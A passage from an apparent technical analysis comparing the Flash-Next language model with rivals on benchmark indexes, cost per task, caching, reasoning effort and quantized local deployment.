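| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 52 | 38 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 | – | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Luna (max) | – | – | 28 |

A dash means the sources used here give no score for that version. The score of 32 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is for the model's October update.

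Scores on different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are not directly comparable. Flash-Next scores 40 on version 4.3, but in August it had 56, above the 52 that Willison (2026) reports for Qwen3.8-27B that month in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 42 on version 4.3 to 28 on version 5.0.2, so Qwen4-Max's 43 on version 5.0.1 represents a much stronger model than Flash-Next's 40 on version 4.3.

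The scores fall because harder tests replace easier ones. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* lists GPQA Diamond among the tests in version 4.1.1, and Flash-Next scores 91.7 on it in Alibaba's run. Version 4.3 omits GPQA Diamond but includes GDP.pdf, on which Flash-Next scores 16%. Replacing GPQA Diamond with GDP.pdf at a weight of 10% would lower the index by about 7.6 points without any change in the model.

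Models' rankings can change between versions. GPT-5.6 Luna was one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in August and is two points ahead on version 4.3, so subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't convert scores from one version to another.

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists nine tests for version 5.0.2 of the index, including the software-engineering test FrontierCode-AA 2.0 and a version of Terminal-Bench for scientific research. This version no longer includes SciCode, GDPval-AA or AA-LCR. The leaderboard lists Flash-Next's speed but no index score for it, and it doesn't list the hosted Flash.

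### A common scale for the current rivals

The newest measure that includes Flash-Next is the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis describes as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory. Psychologists developed this method to compare people who took different exams. In a common version, the chance that model $i$ succeeds on test item $j$ is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

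where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ the item's difficulty and $a_j$ how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. A model that scores 30% on hard tests can then rank above one that scores 60% on easy tests, as long as enough other models took both kinds.

Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* gives these scores:

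| Model | Progress Index | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 341 | 2.8T | 104B |
| Tencent Hy4 | 327 | 774B | 50.2B |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | 324 | 552B | 16B |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | 323 | 753B | 40B |
| Flash-Next | 320 | 180B | 6B |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (high) | 319 | 552B | 16B |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 319 | 320B | 18B |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B | 318 | 2.4T | 95B |

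Changing only the effort setting shifts DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score by five points, so differences of a few points on this scale are small. Flash-Next scores between the two DeepSeek results and is best considered level with GLM-5.3-Flash and close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly ahead.

Flash-Next is the smallest model in the table by both total and active parameters. It scores about the same as Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B, Alibaba's own open model with almost 16 times as many active parameters. The two also tie at 40 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. These independent results strongly support Alibaba's claim that the new design is efficient, although newer training methods could also have helped.

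Flash-Next is in the large group only because Artificial Analysis counts all 180B parameters. If it counted only the 125B main model, Flash-Next would belong in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, where the top model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, scores 284. Qwen3.5 122B A10B, an earlier Qwen model that also has 125B parameters in total, scores 261 and uses more active parameters than Flash-Next.

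The Progress Index also allows a rough estimate of Flash-Next's missing version 5 score. Most other open models with Progress scores from 318 to 321 score 28 to 30 on version 5, so Flash-Next would probably score in that range too. This would put it about level with GPT-6 Luna at maximum effort (28) and well above Qwen3.8-27B (20). The estimate could be off by several points because Flash-Next's Progress score may come mostly from older tests and the model's strengths are uneven.

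The comparison also depends on the effort setting. GPT-6 Luna's score falls from 28 at maximum effort to 18 at medium and 10 at low, while Qwen3.8-27B's falls only from 20 at xhigh to 16 at low. If Flash-Next behaves like Qwen3.8-27B, it would keep most of its ability at lower effort.

### GLM-5.3-Flash and the smaller tests

GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is perhaps the most natural rival. It is also open-weight, with a mixed attention design for long contexts, but it uses three times as many active parameters as Flash-Next. LLMBase's *Z.ai* dates its release to 26 August 2026, the same day as Flash-Next.

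GLM-5.3-Flash was slightly ahead of Flash-Next on the August index and leads by two points on version 4.3. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, cites Artificial Analysis results on τ³-Banking, a test of tool use in banking, where GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47% and Flash-Next 45%. Qwen3.8 Max had the highest score at the time, 51.3%. Artificial Analysis later replaced this test with AutomationBench-AA.

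Both models now have scores on τ³-Banking, version 4.3 and the Progress Index. Akash Network's statement that τ³-Banking was the only independent test run on both models with the same method is therefore no longer true.

The gap is wider on KingBench, a small test of coding and agentic tasks. MindStudio's *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next Benchmarks* reports that Flash-Next scored 56 of 80 points and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 63. Both models got full marks for mathematics and for building an agentic pipeline, and nearly all of the difference came from web front ends and 3D graphics.

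Tabbit (2026) describes the KingBench 3 method for an earlier run of the larger GLM-5.3. The benchmark has eight tasks worth ten points each, and every model gets the same prompts. The raw outputs are not public. Flash-Next's 80-point total suggests that it was tested in the same format.

The seven-point gap is less than the value of a single task. If a model's scores typically vary by three points from task to task, its total over eight tasks has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the ranking could easily change with eight different tasks. Both models also got full marks on some tasks, which were too easy to separate them. Without the raw outputs, outsiders can't check whether the points for appearance reflect broken pages or the grader's taste.

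The result is still a useful hint about front-end work because Alibaba's own front-end test, Vision2Web, compares Flash-Next only with other Qwen models. Developers who mainly build web pages may want to try both models on a few of their own designs before choosing.

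## Tokens, time and cost per task

The cost of an agentic task usually depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. Flash-Next's tokens are very cheap, but it uses a lot of them. In Artificial Analysis' tests, its output price is about 21 times lower than Claude Sonnet 5's, but its cost per task is only about five times lower.

### Prices

Alibaba Cloud sets prices for the hosted Flash in yuan. This table gives them per million tokens, with dollar amounts at about 7.3 yuan to the dollar:

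| Where Alibaba processes the request | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, Hong Kong, the EU or the US | 1.094 ($0.15) | 0.117 ($0.016) | 3.427 ($0.47) |
| Beijing, or the "Global" option in other regions | 0.8 ($0.11) | 0.1 ($0.014) | 2.7 ($0.37) |

At the higher rates, Alibaba charges about 89% less for cached input, which is text it has already processed in an earlier request.

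Artificial Analysis uses the same prices of $0.15, $0.016 and $0.47 for Flash-Next. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the input price would be $0.16. The prices were the same in November 2026, when Artificial Analysis still listed a combined price of $0.0882 per million tokens.

That combined price is for a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. Agent runs can contain far less output. On version 5.0.2 of the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8-27B produced 1.3 output tokens per 100 input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis.

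### Why extra steps cost so much

A harness normally sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If the first request has $P$ tokens and each step adds $a$ more, a run of $N$ steps uses this many input tokens:

$$NP + a\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the first request has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, of which the model writes 500. At Flash-Next's prices, a short and a long run would cost:

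| Steps | Input tokens | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 322,000 | $0.013 | $0.052 |
| 64 | 4,672,000 | $0.108 | $0.716 |

The long run has 4.6 times as many steps but costs eight times as much with caching and 14 times as much without it.

The example uses the step counts of Qwen3.8 Max and its predecessor on GDPval-AA. Its input tokens grow 14.5-fold, close to the 15-fold increase The Decoder reports for that benchmark.

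Caching keeps long runs affordable. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.8 Flash Next 176B-A6B · Performance per Dollar* replays real coding-agent sessions and finds that most of each request comes from the cache, with a share of 97% in the 64-step example. A cache generally works only if a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, so a harness that edits or shortens the history can lose much of the discount.

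### The comparison with Claude Sonnet 5

Artificial Analysis measured both models on version 4.3 of its index, with Sonnet 5 at high effort:

| | Flash-Next | Claude Sonnet 5 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $0.15 | $2.00 |
| Cached input price | $0.016 | $0.20 |
| Output price | $0.47 | $10.00 |
| Output tokens per task | 108,000 | 44,000 |
| Reasoning tokens within that output | 72,000 | 28,000 |
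| Cost per task | $0.37 | $1.79 |
| Time per task | 24.3 minutes | 7.2 minutes |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 245 million | 89 million |
| Cost of the whole index | $363 | $2,086 |

Flash-Next generates about 2.5 times as much text per task as Flash. Longer reasoning accounts for most of the difference, but its other output, such as tool calls and answers, is also more than twice as long.

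Even so, output makes up only a small part of the cost. Flash-Next's 108,000 output tokens cost 5 cents per task at $0.47 per million, which leaves 32 cents for input. Sonnet's output costs 44 cents per task, which leaves $1.35 for input. Sonnet's input therefore costs about 4.2 times as much, although its input prices are 12.5 to 13.3 times as high. If both models had a similar share of cached input, Flash-Next used about three times as many input tokens as Sonnet, probably because it took more steps, added more text at each step, or both.

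Flash-Next is still much cheaper, and it scored higher on the index. But the cost per task covers one attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and leaves out the time a person spends checking the result. If an attempt costs $c$, a check costs $r$ and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of one success is

$$\frac{c+r}{p}$$

If checking each attempt cost $2 and both models succeeded half the time, each success would cost $4.74 with Flash-Next and $7.58 with Sonnet. The checking cost would reduce Flash-Next's cost advantage from a factor of five to 1.6, and a modest difference in success rates could matter more than token prices.

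### Where the $363 went

Flash-Next generated 245 million output tokens across the whole index. At $0.47 per million, these cost about $115, or 32% of the $363 total. The other $248 must have gone on input. That would buy 1.7 billion input tokens if none were cached and 15.5 billion if all were. If 90% were cached, it would buy about 8.4 billion, or 34 input tokens for every output token.

Output has a larger share in the bill for the whole index than in the average task, where it is only 14%. Artificial Analysis weights the average task, presumably as it does the index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a tenth as many tasks as AutomationBench-AA but twice the weight, so one terminal task would count about 20 times as much as one business workflow. The bill for the whole index is unweighted and includes many short questions, such as those in HLE, that need little input but lead to long reasoning.

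### Cheaper and more expensive rivals

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a cost per task of $0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and $0.82 for Qwen3.8-27B, both of which appear in Alibaba's launch tables. Both figures are for version 4.3 and the highest effort setting. Flash-Next costs about two-thirds more than the DeepSeek model and less than half as much as Qwen3.8-27B.

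DeepSeek costs less per task than Flash-Next even though its combined price per token is about $0.20, roughly twice Flash-Next's. Artificial Analysis (2026) points to DeepSeek's discount of about 98% on cached input, compared with about 90% at most other companies. If 90% of Flash-Next's input was cached, a 98% discount would lower its cost per task from $0.37 to about $0.24, close to DeepSeek's.

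Costs per task are comparable only within one version of the index. Qwen3.8-27B's cost rose from $0.82 on version 4.3 to $3.53 on version 5.0.2, which uses different tests. Flash-Next's $0.37 would probably also rise on the newer version, even though its token prices haven't changed.

### Time per task

The 24.3 minutes for Flash-Next cover only the time it spends generating text. Anyone running it as an agent also waits for the tools and for the model to start responding at each step. Flash-Next is also slower than Sonnet 5 in short exchanges. A 500-token answer, including the thinking before it, takes 49 seconds with Flash-Next and 18 seconds with Sonnet 5.

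Artificial Analysis' list of large open models has newer figures. It now calculates time per task by dividing output tokens by speed, so multiplying the two gives the approximate number of tokens:

| Model | Tokens per second | Minutes per task | Implied output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Next | 74 | 33.2 | 147,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 55 | 40.7 | 134,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max) | 163 | 14.2 | 139,000 |

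The three models generate similar amounts of text, but DeepSeek finishes in less than half the time because its servers generate it more than twice as fast. Flash-Next has fewer active parameters than DeepSeek, so its architecture is unlikely to be the reason it is slower. Serving many users at once on the same chips lowers a provider's costs but slows the output each user gets. Alibaba or another provider could therefore shorten these times without changing the model.

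### Reasoning effort

Lowering the reasoning effort doesn't always save time or money on agentic tasks, according to the model card that Unsloth reproduces. Each response may come sooner, but the model may analyse the problem too little, fail more often and retry, which can increase both the total time and the number of tokens.

The card gives no measurements, and Artificial Analysis lists Flash-Next at only one setting. It has tested Qwen3.8-27B, which offers the same three levels, at each of them:

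| Qwen3.8-27B setting | Index version 4.3 | Index version 5.0.2 | Minutes per task (5.0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xhigh | 34 | 20 | 28.8 |
| medium | 28 | 18 | 23.3 |
| low | 26 | 16 | 19.7 |
| Thinking off | 22 | 10 | 13.3 |

For this model, lower effort did shorten the average task but also lowered the score. Some of the shorter runs may have failed sooner, so the table doesn't rule out the problem Alibaba describes.

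A user who reruns a failed task until it succeeds needs $1/p$ attempts on average, where $p$ is the success rate per attempt. Low effort took 68% as long as xhigh, so it would save time overall only if its success rate was above 68% of the rate at xhigh. If xhigh solved half of a user's tasks, low would have to solve more than 34%. Flash-Next may respond differently, which developers can check by running a sample of their own tasks at two settings and counting all tokens, including those from retries.

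Another setting, preserved thinking, keeps the model's reasoning from earlier messages. It is on by default, and Alibaba recommends it for agents because the model doesn't have to work out the same things again. It also makes the history longer, so more tokens are re-sent at each step. If Flash-Next spread 72,000 reasoning tokens evenly over 64 steps, re-sending them would add about 2.3 million input tokens, which cost less than four cents at the cached price. Turning the setting off could cost more, because deleting old reasoning changes the text and can prevent the provider from using its cache.

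### Quantized copies

People who run Flash-Next themselves don't pay per token, but they need enough memory for its weights. At the original 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 355 gigabytes. Quantization reduces this by storing the weights with fewer bits.

In a common 4-bit method, a group of weights shares one scale, and the file records each weight as one of 16 evenly spaced levels. If the weights in a group range from −0.10 to 0.20, the levels are 0.02 apart, and the software stores a weight of 0.073 as 0.08. Each rounding error is small, but together they can change which token the model outputs.

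Unsloth measured this for ten quantized versions. Its table has no column labels, but the second number for each version appears to be how often the version's most likely next token matches the original model's:

| Version | Size | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| UD-IQ1_S | 72.5 GB | 77.3% |
| UD-Q2_K_XL | 78.9 GB | 82.7% |
| UD-Q3_K_XL | 90.0 GB | 88.3% |
| UD-Q4_K_XL | 111.3 GB | 92.3% |
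| UD-Q5_K_XL | 158.3 GB | 93.7% |
| Q8_0 | 188.2 GB | 94.1% |

Willison tried the two smallest versions in this table on his desktop machine. Above 111 gigabytes, extra memory brings little improvement. Even the 8-bit version differs from the original on about 6% of tokens, perhaps mostly where two candidate tokens were almost equally likely.

The table is a good guide to which versions stay closest to the original, but it doesn't show how many points the 72.5-gigabyte version would lose on DeepSWE. A different token may be a harmless synonym or a wrong file name, and Unsloth doesn't say how much text it used.

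The smallest version is also less compressed than its "1-bit" label suggests. Unsloth keeps the 51B n-gram table at 4 bits or more because stronger compression would damage the model, so the table alone takes up at least 25 gigabytes. The other weights use about three bits each on average.

*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-AWQ*, by the Hugging Face user yobo2u, tested a more selective version on actual tasks. AWQ is a 4-bit method that better preserves the weights that affect the output most. This version applies AWQ only to the experts that the router chooses between and leaves the rest of the model at its original precision. By the dimensions in the model card, those experts contain about 121B of the 180B parameters, so the whole model should shrink to roughly 180 gigabytes.

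The test compared the quantized model with a baseline, presumably the original, on 148 cases. The quantized model solved every case that the baseline solved. It passed all 25 tests of tool use, all ten of reading text in images and all three of finding information in a 30,000-token input.

With no losses in 148 cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of such losses is below about 2% on similar tasks. For tool use alone, the upper limit is 11%. Three retrieval tests are too few to establish much. Long agent runs could reveal damage that short tests miss. If quantization added a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, 47% of 64-step runs would contain at least one such mistake. Running the original and quantized weights on DeepSWE in the same harness would be a much better test for coding agents.

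According to SemiAnalysis, Qwen describes the performance of the 8-bit version it publishes as nearly identical to the original's. That is plausible at 8 bits, but the description includes no scores.

### Speed on local hardware

On four Nvidia A800 chips, yobo2u's version generates 154 tokens per second for a single request. With 32 requests at once, the total rises to 1,829, or about 57 per request. The wait before the first token is 3.4 seconds for a 32K-token input and 14.6 seconds for 131K, so a long history is slow to process if it isn't in the cache.

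The page also reports speed gains of up to 8.5% from better chip settings, measured against an earlier configuration of the same quantized model. It gives no speed for the original weights, so the effect of quantization on speed is unknown.

Unsloth reports that multi-token prediction makes generation 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. On a single RTX 6000 Pro, an Nvidia workstation card, the speed rises from 100 to 170 tokens per second, more than twice what Artificial Analysis measured for Flash-Next on Alibaba's servers. The gains are smaller on machines with slower memory, such as older Macs.
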